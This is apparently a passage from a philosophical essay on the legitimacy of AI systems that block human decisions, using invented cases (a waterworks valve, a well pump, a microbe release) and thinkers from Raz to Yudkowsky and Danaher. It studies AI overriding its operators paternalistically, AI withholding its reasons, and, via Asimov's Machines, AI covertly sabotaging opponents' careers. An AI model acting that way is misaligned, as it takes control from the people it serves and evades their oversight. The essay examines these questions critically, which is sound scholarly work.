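Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the system's output plausibly does not take into account. In practice this is close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, much as in Raz's account, where an authority's directives exclude only the reasons within its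 remit.

Making the last exception can give better results than always deferring. Suppose that in 40 of the 340 disagreements the engineer has information that the system lacks, perhaps that a contractor replaced the lead pipes in one district last year, and that she is right in 30 of those 40. If she keeps her own answer in those 40 and defers in the rest, she is right 920 times. She has to pick the cases well, because if she were right in fewer than half of them, she would do better to defer every time.

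Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference, though some medical-imaging systems come close. He also argues that his approach helps experts keep their skills, because they must still look for exceptions. But an engineer facing a closed valve can't act on an exception she finds. She would need a way to give the system her information and have it reassess the block.

Some philosophers want people to preserve more of their own judgment, even alongside a benign superintelligence. They follow Aristotle in thinking that judging well is part of living well, and that people lose the ability if they do not practise it. They propose that people *heed* the superintelligence instead of deferring to it. A person first forms her own judgment, then compares it with the machine's, takes any difference seriously as a sign that she may be wrong, and decides in light of both. They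 can defend the extra effort, even if the machine is always right, by comparing it to walking for one's health when one could drive.

Heeding, as they describe it, includes understanding the reasoning behind the machine's opinion. If the engineer can't understand the reasoning, she can only compare answers, so she learns that she was wrong but not why. Heeding also leaves the decision with her. It is a good way to use advice, and a system that overrides people would have to give up some of its control to allow it.

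### Experts and bosses

An engineer can fully accept the system's forecast and still ask why it may give her orders. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the *expert/boss fallacy*. Rost applies this idea to the sentencing program COMPAS, arguing that even if it predicted reoffending better than judges, that would not entitle it to decide who goes to prison. The Wisconsin court similarly let the program inform sentences but not determine them.

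Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. Even if you have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would manage the money better, you have no right to manage it. Raz can accommodate this example, since it matters a lot that people decide for themselves how to run their finances.

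Another of their examples is harder for Raz to answer. Someone with a knack for picking the fastest supermarket queue has no right to pick yours, even though few people care about choosing their own queue. Raz can reply that his conditions are not always sufficient, but then he has to explain what the queue expert lacks, and the AI system may lack it too.

The engineers differ from the shopper because other people drink the water. Their duty to the residents may well require them to follow the best forecast they can get, which would make it wrong to ignore the block. But this duty comes from the residents' claim to safe water. If a stranger phoned with an equally reliable forecast, the engineers would have just as much reason to stop, and nobody would say the stranger had authority over the plant.

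Some of Raz's critics conclude that political authority requires a special connection between rulers and the people they rule. Raz discusses whether consent or membership of a community could provide one. If no such connection were required, a foreign company with a better system could issue binding rules to a city's engineers without being asked.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund requires that a justification for authority be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. This excludes unreasonable views but includes many mistaken ones, so it is not enough for the justification to be true. Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but he argues that people could reasonably doubt any proposal to put a particular group in charge, since even a well-educated group may share biases that nobody has identified.

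Putting an AI system in charge avoids one difficulty with such proposals, because it does not rank some citizens as wiser than others. But the system's training may have produced biases that nobody has identified, and a resident can reasonably doubt a company's assurance that the system has none. Independent tests might settle that doubt for a forecast about lead, but not for the weights the system gives to harms and benefits.

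How hard the requirement is to meet depends heavily on which views count as qualified. No water authority could meet it if the view of a resident who rejects all chemistry counts, but the system might meet it easily if the only views that count are those of people persuaded by the published tests.

### Guardians and equals

Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) examines *guardianship*, the idea that the people who know best how to govern should do so. The idea goes back to Plato. Guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and reliably want to achieve it. According to Rost's summary, Dahl thinks these demands are practically impossible to meet and that no identifiable group has shown the necessary competence.

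Dahl also distinguishes delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate can find another surgeon, but people under guardians cannot replace them. By this distinction, an AI system resembles the surgeon if the utility's board can switch it off, and is a guardian if the board cannot. Dahl adds that public decisions are rarely just technical, because they involve weighing one good against another under uncertainty, and an expert in chemistry has no special ability to do that.

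Daniel Viehoff rejects rule by experts without questioning their expertise. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), he bases the authority of democratic decisions on the value of living together as equals. A friendship would suffer if the richer friend always decided where the two went on holiday because she could afford to go alone. If they toss a coin instead, each has a reason to accept the result, even if she thinks it is the worse choice. Voting can similarly let citizens settle a question without some dominating the others, and a citizen who ignored the result because she knew better would be claiming a higher position than the rest.

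A test based on performance has trouble explaining why a democratic law binds even people who know better than the legislature. By that test alone, a chemist who knew more than the legislature could ignore its drinking-water law while her neighbours had to obey it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. Raz's defenders could accept that the law as such doesn't bind the chemist but say that she usually has other reasons to obey it, such as keeping the water system predictable.

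### The case for rule by competence

Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), agrees with Estlund that knowledge alone gives nobody a right to rule. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from power. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to have any power over them used competently and in good faith. He concludes that a society may limit the political power of badly informed voters if that works better than democracy. Rost describes rule by a superintelligence as the logical extreme of this argument.

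Residents have a strong claim to competent decisions about their water. But the engineers who switched Washington to chloramine were not like the careless jury, because nobody yet knew what the chlorine was doing to the pipes. Brennan's principle would disqualify them only if competence meant matching the best judge available, and that standard would disqualify almost everyone once a sufficiently capable AI system was available. Even then, the system would not be in charge, because the board could ask for a second engineering opinion or refer the change to the state.

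Richard Arneson goes further in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that nobody has a basic right to power over others and that a vote is a form of such power. He thinks people should have this power only to the extent that it produces the best results, including the protection of people's rights. Estlund's question therefore applies to voters too, since it is unclear what makes 51 per cent of a city the boss of the other 49. Arneson can reply to Viehoff that a government treats people as equals when it gives their interests equal weight, and that an equal say is valuable if it helps to achieve this.

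Stone and Mittelstadt reject the view that good results make power legitimate. They think people can still have a moral complaint about why this particular party was entitled to decide. Arneson thinks people have no such complaint if every feasible alternative would have been worse. Few airline passengers feel wronged by having no vote on how to land the plane. But they chose to board, whereas residents cannot easily choose another water supply, so the example does not show that competence would be enough without consent.

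Arneson's view also requires the AI system to produce better results than any feasible alternative, including a human board that sees its forecasts and can lift a block. Somebody would have to be able to measure those results as well.

### A ruler without faults

Rost asks whether the case against guardianship depends on human limitations or on the nature of governing. If a system never made a factual mistake and had no interests of its own, Dahl's doubts about finding guardians who are wise and good enough would no longer apply, nor would the fear that power would corrupt them. Hélène Landemore's argument for democracy, that diverse groups deliberating together outperform individual experts, would fail too. Rost notes that her argument may not hold even against an imperfect AI, because it assumes that everyone involved thinks in broadly the same way.

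Estlund's requirement would apply even to a faultless system, because it concerns what people can reasonably accept. If residents could not tell a faultless system from one that only appeared faultless, they could still reasonably doubt it, and it would also fail Raz's condition that people be able to recognize a legitimate authority. Making the system easier to check would help with both problems in a way that improving its decisions would not.

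Dahl's point about weighing goods holds only if the right answer depends on what the residents decide to care about, because the system could not then find the answer without them. If there is instead a fact about how much cancer risk is worth accepting for less lead, the faultless system would get it right. In either case, people who had given up control would be unable to take it back and would lose practice in governing themselves.

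Viehoff's argument from equality concerns relations between people, so it applies differently to rule by a machine. Under a machine that answered to nobody, all citizens would be equal because none would have a say. Few democrats would be satisfied with that, so they must value having a say in decisions as well as having no less say than others. In practice, somebody chooses a system's goals, and the usual complaint about unequal power then applies to the developer or the board. Rost also cites Thomas Christiano's view that people must be able to recognise that institutions treat them as equals. A system that treated everyone equally by a method nobody could follow would not meet that standard.

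Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses still applies when an AI system knows better, because it already assumes that the expert knows more. Raz's independence condition also still applies. If it matters that a city decides for itself how to weigh one risk against another, someone else's decision is not a substitute, even if it is perfect.

A system with no right to command may still be justified in blocking a particular act. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that South Africa's apartheid government was plainly illegitimate, yet it was justified in enforcing the law against murder because this prevented murders. Preventing lead poisoning might similarly justify the waterworks' system in holding the valve shut. But that would not oblige the engineers to obey its next rule, or settle who should decide about the city's water.

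## Restricting people for their own good and for the good of others

Whether a block is justified depends partly on who would suffer the harm it prevents. At the waterworks, the engineers want to make the change, but the residents would drink the lead. In two more invented cases, the risk falls on different people.

One of the engineers lives alone outside the city and drinks from a well that her father dug. Her household AI system shuts off the pump because it forecasts a 17 per cent chance that the water will make her seriously ill, and it cannot explain the forecast in a way she can follow. In another case, a laboratory wants to release an engineered microbe that removes by-products from water. A different AI system stops the release because it forecasts a tiny chance that the microbe will spread and make the world's fresh water undrinkable.

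Only the engineer would be harmed by a mistake about her well, and only she knows what the well means to her. Raz's independence condition protects choices like this, where deciding for herself may matter more than deciding correctly. Overruling her therefore requires a strong justification. The residents would bear a risk that someone else chose, so the engineers cannot justify the switch by their own willingness to take that risk. The microbe would endanger people whom nobody can consult, including future generations, and the damage would be irreversible. That supports blocking it at a much lower probability of harm. But almost any activity carries some tiny chance of disaster, so a system that could block on such grounds could restrict almost anyone.

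A block that protects other people can still be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of stopping companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers, who accept the risk. Similarly, if the residents learned about the lead and voted for chloramine anyway, the block would be paternalistic towards those who voted for chloramine, though it would still protect their children and the people who voted against it.

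### The man on the bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes a person about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. Mill argues that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may grab him and pull him back without really making him less free, because freedom means being able to do what one wants, and he has no wish to end up in the water. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

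Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes two views. *Soft paternalism* permits stopping people only if their choice is uninformed or involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* permits stopping even an informed, voluntary choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him until someone could find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe, and would let him go if he did, even if he meant to kill himself. A hard paternalist might keep holding him.

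An AI system with superior forecasts may seem to need only soft paternalism. The engineer does not know what the system has detected in her well, so her decision to drink from it is uninformed. Even opponents of hard paternalism allow others to stop such a choice. People never know what a far more capable system knows, so this argument would cover every restriction the system imposed on them for their own good.

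Some philosophers would reject the first step. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues against the common view that ignorance makes people's decisions less autonomous. Someone who takes the wrong road because she misremembers the map has still made her own decision. But a soft paternalist need not claim that the engineer lacks autonomy. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism by whether the person chose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way, and the engineer, who meant to drink water, did not choose to be poisoned.

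The argument is weaker at justifying how long the restriction lasts. Mill lets people hold the man only until they can warn him. In the version in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017), an interpreter is on the way, so that restriction is also temporary. But if nobody can ever make the reason clear to the engineer, the pump will stay off for good and she will never get her decision back, just as if the system had used hard paternalism from the start.

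However, a warning does not need to include the full reason, since people can weigh a harm without knowing its mechanism. The household system can tell the engineer that she has a 17 per cent chance of serious illness, and she can weigh that against her attachment to the well. Patients consent to general anaesthesia in a similar way, although nobody fully understands how it works. Under soft paternalism, the system must turn the pump back on once it has given the warning, so in most cases the argument justifies only a delay.

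The engineer might hear the warning and not believe it. Soft paternalism differs from hard paternalism only if it respects a choice made after a fair warning, even when the person thinks the warning is wrong. A defender of the block could say that the engineer is still ignorant, because she thinks the risk is 1 per cent when it is really 17. But if disbelief counts as ignorance, no choice against the system's advice can be informed, and soft paternalism permits everything that hard paternalism does. Test pilots also choose to fly knowing that they don't know all the risks.

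A permanent restriction is easiest to defend when people have no concept of the harm, because then even a warning fails. Adults in that position differ from the children whom Mill allows others to protect, because children grow up. When Mill describes governing workers as if they were children, which he rejects for free countries, he describes it as an education that prepares them for freedom. An AI system that restricted people because of a permanent gap in understanding would not prepare them for freedom.

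### What people would want if they knew more

When the system cannot warn the engineer, its defenders can appeal to what she would want if she understood. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

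Yudkowsky classifies volitions by their distance from what a person actually decides. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the person as they are now could not understand the volition. The man on the bridge is a short-distance case. A block that nobody could explain to the engineer would depend on a long-distance volition.

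Yudkowsky would let people depart only slightly from what another person says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky expects more of a powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie granting a wish that it knows will kill him, even if it warned Fred and he told it to stop arguing. The example supports refusing to help more than it supports blocking, because the genie would itself cause Fred's death, while a household system that left the pump running would only fail to prevent the engineer's illness.

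Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start from the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and leave options open where they diverged.

Yudkowsky gives vetoes more weight than positive instructions. Suppose our distant future selves would very probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he does not think it would justify filling their lives with cheesecake. In his view, our future selves should have strong power to say "Wait! Stop!", even when we cannot understand why. Later in the essay, he treats such rules as features of a good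 future world that humanity might choose, and is no longer sure that programmers should build them in from the start.

A veto that people cannot understand is fairly safe if leaving things alone does little harm. At the waterworks, however, a veto on chloramine means that residents keep drinking by-products that may cause cancer. This veto has victims too, and they need as good a justification for it as they would for an order to act.

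Yudkowsky also admits that programmers would choose the initial procedure for working out the idealised wish, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He considers appointing a final judge who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the project, but not steer it. One of his correspondents, Christian Rovner, worried that the majority's extrapolated wishes could be used to coerce a minority. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible, but thought that a collective procedure could later adopt individual rights, whereas a procedure that began with individual wishes could never become collective.

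The same difficulty arises with a single person. The engineer might give up the well if she had a doctor's knowledge, but she might keep it if she had thought longer about her father. Both versions of her would know more than she does now, so telling the household system to find out what she would want if she knew more does not determine which version it should obey.

A better-informed version of a person may also have little in common with the real person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern in a mathematical game will die out. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed version of someone would still have the standing to say what is good for that person,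 because so much knowledge and experience would change them.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) suggests a partial answer. His traveller, Lonnie, craves milk but is dehydrated and would do better with clear fluids. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, given who he is now. Similarly, the informed engineer could say that the real engineer should keep her well, even though the informed one would no longer care about it. This makes the adviser's strange tastes less of a problem, but the real engineer still can't tell whether the system has identified the right adviser.

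In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether the person restricted is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which can include her ideal self, or by one entirely outside it. An AI system that justifies a restriction by her volition relies on the idea that the standard is internal. The less she would recognise her ideal self, the less using its standard differs from imposing someone else's values on her.

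### Whether hypothetical consent binds

Even if the system correctly predicts what the engineer would agree to, she has not agreed to it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to water that would have been there under other conditions, which doesn't help a thirsty person. Consent changes what others may do because somebody gives it, so consent that nobody has given seems to change nothing.

He also sets out an argument that hypothetical consent is superfluous. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Doctors are allowed to treat her because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live. But then her wish to live is enough to justify the treatment, and the imagined consent adds nothing.

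One reply is that patients with the same medical need would not all consent to treatment. A patient whose religion forbids transfusions would refuse one, and many people think that doctors should then leave her untreated. Predicting consent therefore at least makes doctors consider her own commitments, and not only what is good for patients in general.

Enoch separates two reasons for caring about autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own affairs, and *non-alienation* is living in line with one's deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. If the engineer cares deeply about living to see her grandchildren grow up, a block that protects her health is less alien to her than one based on a stranger's values, but it still takes the final say away from her. T. M. Scanlon's test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably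 reject a principle, avoids predicting individual consent but also has difficulties with reasons that nobody can follow.

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against hiding this loss. In a passage reprinted in The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, he allows that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for goals they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that they have in some sense already chosen those goals and so are not being coerced. By this standard, the household system could tell the engineer that it has overruled her for her own good, but not that she really wanted the pump off.

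Yudkowsky largely agrees. He writes that coherent extrapolated volition would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He thinks of it as emergency help for humanity, and suspects that seeing its reasoning would harm people, because they should work out their own philosophies. His proposal would therefore at most justify what an AI does to people, without giving them a duty to obey. He says he could imagine entrusting the world to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a comprehensible reason.

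### Coercion in the service of a person's own ends

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercive paternalism without relying on anyone's imagined consent. She argues that people are predictably bad at reaching their own goals, and that letting them wreck their plans does not respect them. She would ban cigarettes, for example. In her view, a restriction is justified only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and achieves its aim at least as efficiently as any alternative.

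Conly's paternalism is hard in Feinberg's sense, since many smokers know the risks. But it is also *weak*, because it corrects how people pursue their ends but not the ends themselves. A weak paternalist would make a driver wear a seat belt if the driver prefers safety to convenience. A *strong* paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he truly prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

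If the engineer values her health above everything else, Conly's conditions might justify shutting off her well. Mill's claim that she is the best judge of the risk would not prevent this. According to the editor's summary of *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's essay on Mill, Mill's utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interference. A system that judged her risks much better than she did could overcome that presumption. But she could not check whether the shutoff met Conly's conditions, because the system cannot explain what it is protecting her from, whereas Conly has laws in mind, which legislators can debate and researchers can evaluate.

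Critics of paternalism object to the attitude behind it, even when it works. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism means taking over a matter that is someone else's to decide because one thinks one's own judgment or agency is better. She thinks this insults people even if they benefit, and that it can be paternalistic even if it isn't meant to benefit them. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone because one doubts that she can manage a decision well even with the relevant information. He objects that this treats her as if she lacked an adult's ability to plan her own life, and so denies her standing as a free and equal citizen.

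Quong's condition about information fits the earlier point about warnings. Shutting off the pump until the engineer has heard the forecast doesn't imply doubt about her ability to judge it, but keeping the pump off afterwards does.

Conly can reply that recognising limits everyone shares is not an insult. The household system outperforms all humans, so blocking the engineer does not imply that she is less capable than her neighbours. This reply weakens Quong's objection more than Shiffrin's. If the decision about the well belongs to the engineer, the system takes it over whether or not anyone else would have decided better. Even if a machine cannot insult her, the company that gave it control of her pump has decided that the system's forecast should replace her judgment.

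Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) takes protection to an extreme. Humanoid robots arrive in a small town with instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They stop people from driving, shaving with a razor and doing anything else that might injure them, and they fit houses with doors that humans cannot open. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up content. The main character, Underhill, then tells them that he is happy too, to avoid the same operation.

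Most of the humanoids' rules forbid things that really are dangerous, so a test that considers one restriction at a time might approve many of them. Together, the rules leave people with nothing to do. Anyone applying Conly's conditions would therefore have to count the burden of existing restrictions along with that of each new one. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give another reason why the humanoids fail. They hold that an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance the plans that matter to them, and they list unjustified paternalism as one way it can fail to do so.

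The operation on Sledge also shows a problem with predicting regret. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for giving Fred box B is that Fred would be satisfied with it afterwards. Sledge is also satisfied after his operation, but this doesn't justify it, because the humanoids produced his satisfaction by changing him in a way he would have fought. A prediction of later approval therefore counts only if the person would also accept what causes that approval. Yudkowsky cites the story as an example of designers who protect life and prevent distress but leave out liberty.

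*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) raises these questions about systems that people may soon use. Its authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They acknowledge that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden values, pushes users towards a narrow set of goals and justifies doing so as kindness. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume that human wishes would converge if people knew more.

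Their solution is to let users and communities choose the goals. In what they call *consented guidance*, a user authorises a system to help align her immediate actions with her deeper aims. In *technocratic imposition*, others define or enforce those aims for her. They compare consented guidance to hiring a doctor or lawyer, where the client benefits from the professional's superior knowledge but keeps the final choice.

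Actual consent of this kind avoids Enoch's problem with imagined consent. The engineer could authorise the household system to shut off her pump whenever it forecasts serious illness, even if she cannot follow the forecasts. If she changes her mind when the pump shuts off and can cancel the authorisation on the spot, the block is no stronger than a warning. If she has to wait a week to cancel, she is bound by a decision she actually made, but she has time to reconsider and any reactance has time to fade. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open how users can give meaningful consent and who specifies the values. Her consent would cover only her own well, so it could not authorise a system to restrict anyone else.

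### Small risks to other people

Mill's *harm principle* holds that society may interfere with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Mill thinks that probable damage to others can justify interference, but does not always do so. For example, someone who wins a job in an overcrowded profession harms the other applicants, but he thinks society is right to allow it.

The harm principle is hard to apply when the probability of harm is small. Suppose that ten million people each make one car journey a year, and that each journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger. Each journey will almost certainly hurt nobody, yet about ten people will die each year. The principle would forbid driving and most other activities if any chance of harm justified a restriction, but if harm had to be probable, it would permit all ten million journeys and also the switch to chloramine,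 which has a 17 per cent chance of harm.

A more workable version compares the probability and size of the harm with what people lose through the restriction. This comparison supports the block at the waterworks, as the earlier calculation showed. Whether it supports restricting the journeys depends on how much people value them. Societies accept thousands of road deaths a year because they value driving highly.

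Better forecasts could reduce the number of restrictions. A law has to allow or forbid all ten million journeys, but a system that could detect the dangerous ones would need to stop only a few. If it caught every dangerous journey and five out of six stops were false alarms, as at the waterworks, it would stop 60 journeys a year and save ten lives. Many people would prefer that to a ban, although a ban treats everyone alike and is easy to understand. Under the system, each of the 60 drivers would find her car disabled for no reason she could see, and most of them would have harmed nobody.

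Better forecasts also reveal more risks to act on. Mill thought that governments abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because one can fairly say that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. A system that could trace the distant effects of ordinary actions could make many more such claims, and many of them would be true. The decision about which risks are too small to act on would then matter more than any single forecast, and the people living with the restrictions have as much claim to make it as the system's developer.

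Prevention also has milder forms. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because people need poisons for useful purposes. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. To prevent misuse, an AI system could keep a record instead of refusing, if the threat of later punishment would deter people. A record would not help with lead pipes, because the engineers mean no harm and the water would still be unsafe.

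### Dangers to everyone

Records and punishment are no use after a catastrophe that nobody survives to investigate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world today.

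Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people have very varied motives. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One safeguard he describes is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI programs scan the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks dangerous. He presents this as a possible response with serious dangers of its own, not as a policy to adopt now.

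Such a scheme stretches the harm principle a long way, since it would put billions of harmless people under surveillance to stop a few dangerous ones. Émile Torres, in *Against Longtermism* (2021), sees Bostrom's willingness to consider it as a sign that concern for humanity's long-term future can be used to excuse extreme measures. Bryan Caplan had already raised a more specific problem in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because their leaders died and their citizens could see freer countries abroad. Under a world government there would be no freer countries to see, and better surveillance would make opposition harder, so a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself cause one, a tyranny that might last indefinitely.

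Weighing harm by its probability also becomes unreliable at this scale. A one-in-a-billion chance that the microbe would kill all 8 billion people amounts to eight deaths on average. By that measure, a system could justify blocking almost anything by citing a sufficiently terrible outcome. But nobody can check a probability that small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that an argument for a tiny probability may contain a mistake. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model behind the forecast is wrong, the true risk depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is in that case, and the stated figure gives almost no information about that.

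This uncertainty applies to the laboratory's reassurances as much as to the system's warning, so it is not a reason to go ahead with the release. It favours measures that don't depend on the exact figure, such as testing the microbe in a sealed tank. Blocking the release until the laboratory has run that test is much easier to justify than blocking it permanently, and it requires no worldwide surveillance.

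Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) imagines restrictions for everyone's benefit that are mild and apparently successful. Four Machines manage the world's economy and have ended war and hunger. Stephen Byerley, the world's political leader, notices small failures that should not happen, including a canal behind schedule and a mine producing too little. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, concludes that the Machines are causing these failures on purpose so that members of a movement opposed to the Machines lose their positions of influence. The Machines think humanity would suffer if the movement succeeded.

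A few lost jobs do much less harm than a war, so the Machines could pass a test that only weighed harms. But the people who lose their jobs have not been accused of anything, and they cannot defend themselves because they don't know that anyone has acted against them. The Machines also treat opposition to them as a danger to humanity. That may be true in the story, but a Machine with a hidden fault would have the same reason to remove the people most likely to notice it.

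Byerley complains that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces and wars always decided its future. She overlooks that people could at least argue about those forces and replace leaders who handled them badly. She also suggests that the Machines keep quiet to spare people's pride. She may not be able to understand what the ultimate good of humanity requires, but in a single conversation she works out why particular people lost their jobs, so the Machines could have told those people why.

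## Giving reasons to people who cannot follow them

Asimov's Machines withheld reasons that people could have understood. But the waterworks' system could display its whole forecast and the engineers would still not know why it had blocked chloramine. Many philosophers think that nobody may exercise power over other people without being able to justify it to them. If people must be able to follow a justification, a system that restricts them for reasons they cannot understand can never be legitimate, however good its decisions are.

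### What everyone could accept

John Rawls starts *Political Liberalism* (1993) from the fact that free citizens will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good. A state therefore cannot justify its laws to all of them by appealing to one view of these matters. As Rost summarises Rawls's principle, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. *Public reason* consists of the considerations that citizens can offer each other despite their differences. Rawls counts widely shared beliefs, common-sense reasoning and uncontroversial scientific results among these considerations.

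A forecast that nobody can explain is none of these. But Rawls applied his demand mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and the choice of a disinfectant is neither. Most voters already live under drinking-water limits whose chemistry they could not explain. Rawls asks that they be able to endorse the arrangements for setting those limits.

According to Rost, Rawls tests the content of a law's justification, while the philosopher Jürgen Habermas tests whether the law grew out of real deliberation among free and equal citizens. A clear explanation of the danger from lead might satisfy Rawls, but it would not satisfy Habermas if the system had announced the rule without any debate.

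T. M. Scanlon's test applies to individual acts as well as to states. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, one compares the strongest complaint any person has against a principle with the strongest complaint anyone would have against the alternatives. If the principle lets the system block dangerous changes, the engineers can complain that they lose control of their plant. The parents of a child poisoned by lead would have a much more serious complaint against a principle that let the engineers go ahead.

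That comparison seems to favour the block, but it depends on how likely the poisoning is, and only the system has grounds for the 17 per cent estimate. Scanlon asks what people *could* reasonably reject, which may not depend on what they can find out. A block could therefore pass his test even though nobody subject to it can tell that it passes. The engineers would know what kind of fact would justify the block, but not whether it was true in this case.

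### Knowing only the purpose

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that this gap in understanding damages legitimacy. *Algocracy* is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. Danaher is not worried about machines seizing power, only about public bodies that adopt useful programs one after another. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

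1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar goods together, so anyone could find a book among the other books. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space. Workers understand that the purpose is to save space and time, but they need a computer to plot their route to each item.

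Danaher argues that treating citizens as moral equals means that people under coercion can examine and challenge the factors that lead to a decision, though they need not know every detail. On his view, if a program selects people for tax audits, it is not enough for them to know that it looks for likely evaders. Trade secrets and machine learning make it difficult to examine and challenge these factors. So does building each new algorithm on top of older ones, because a result may then come from the interaction of many programs that no single person wrote.

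But Danaher does not want to abolish such systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and he expects algorithms to bring benefits, such as catching more tax evasion. They might also improve the procedure if careful designers could keep out the prejudices that affect human officials. Counting results toward legitimacy is hard to reconcile with his first premise, which makes understanding a requirement. If a society can trade some understanding for better results, a system that prevented enough lead poisoning might be legitimate on balance even though nobody could follow it.

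### Why power has to be public

Lazar explains more fully why understanding matters and how much of it people need. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some people and organisations use AI to govern others, often with high stakes.
2. Unless an extremely valuable goal requires an exception, they may govern only if they do so legitimately and with proper authority.
3. They meet those two standards only if the people who authorise them can find out that they do.
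4. People can find this out only if those in power can explain how they decide.
5. So those in power must be able to explain how they decide, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can use.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, the *publicity requirement*. Lazar imagines a state that always uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens have no way to discover whether it follows its own rules or has any right to govern. They cannot hold the state to account, because they could never detect a breach. He also argues that they are not the state's equals. In his view, a social relation consists partly in how people understand it, so people who cannot tell whether someone is treating them as equals do not have a relation of equality.

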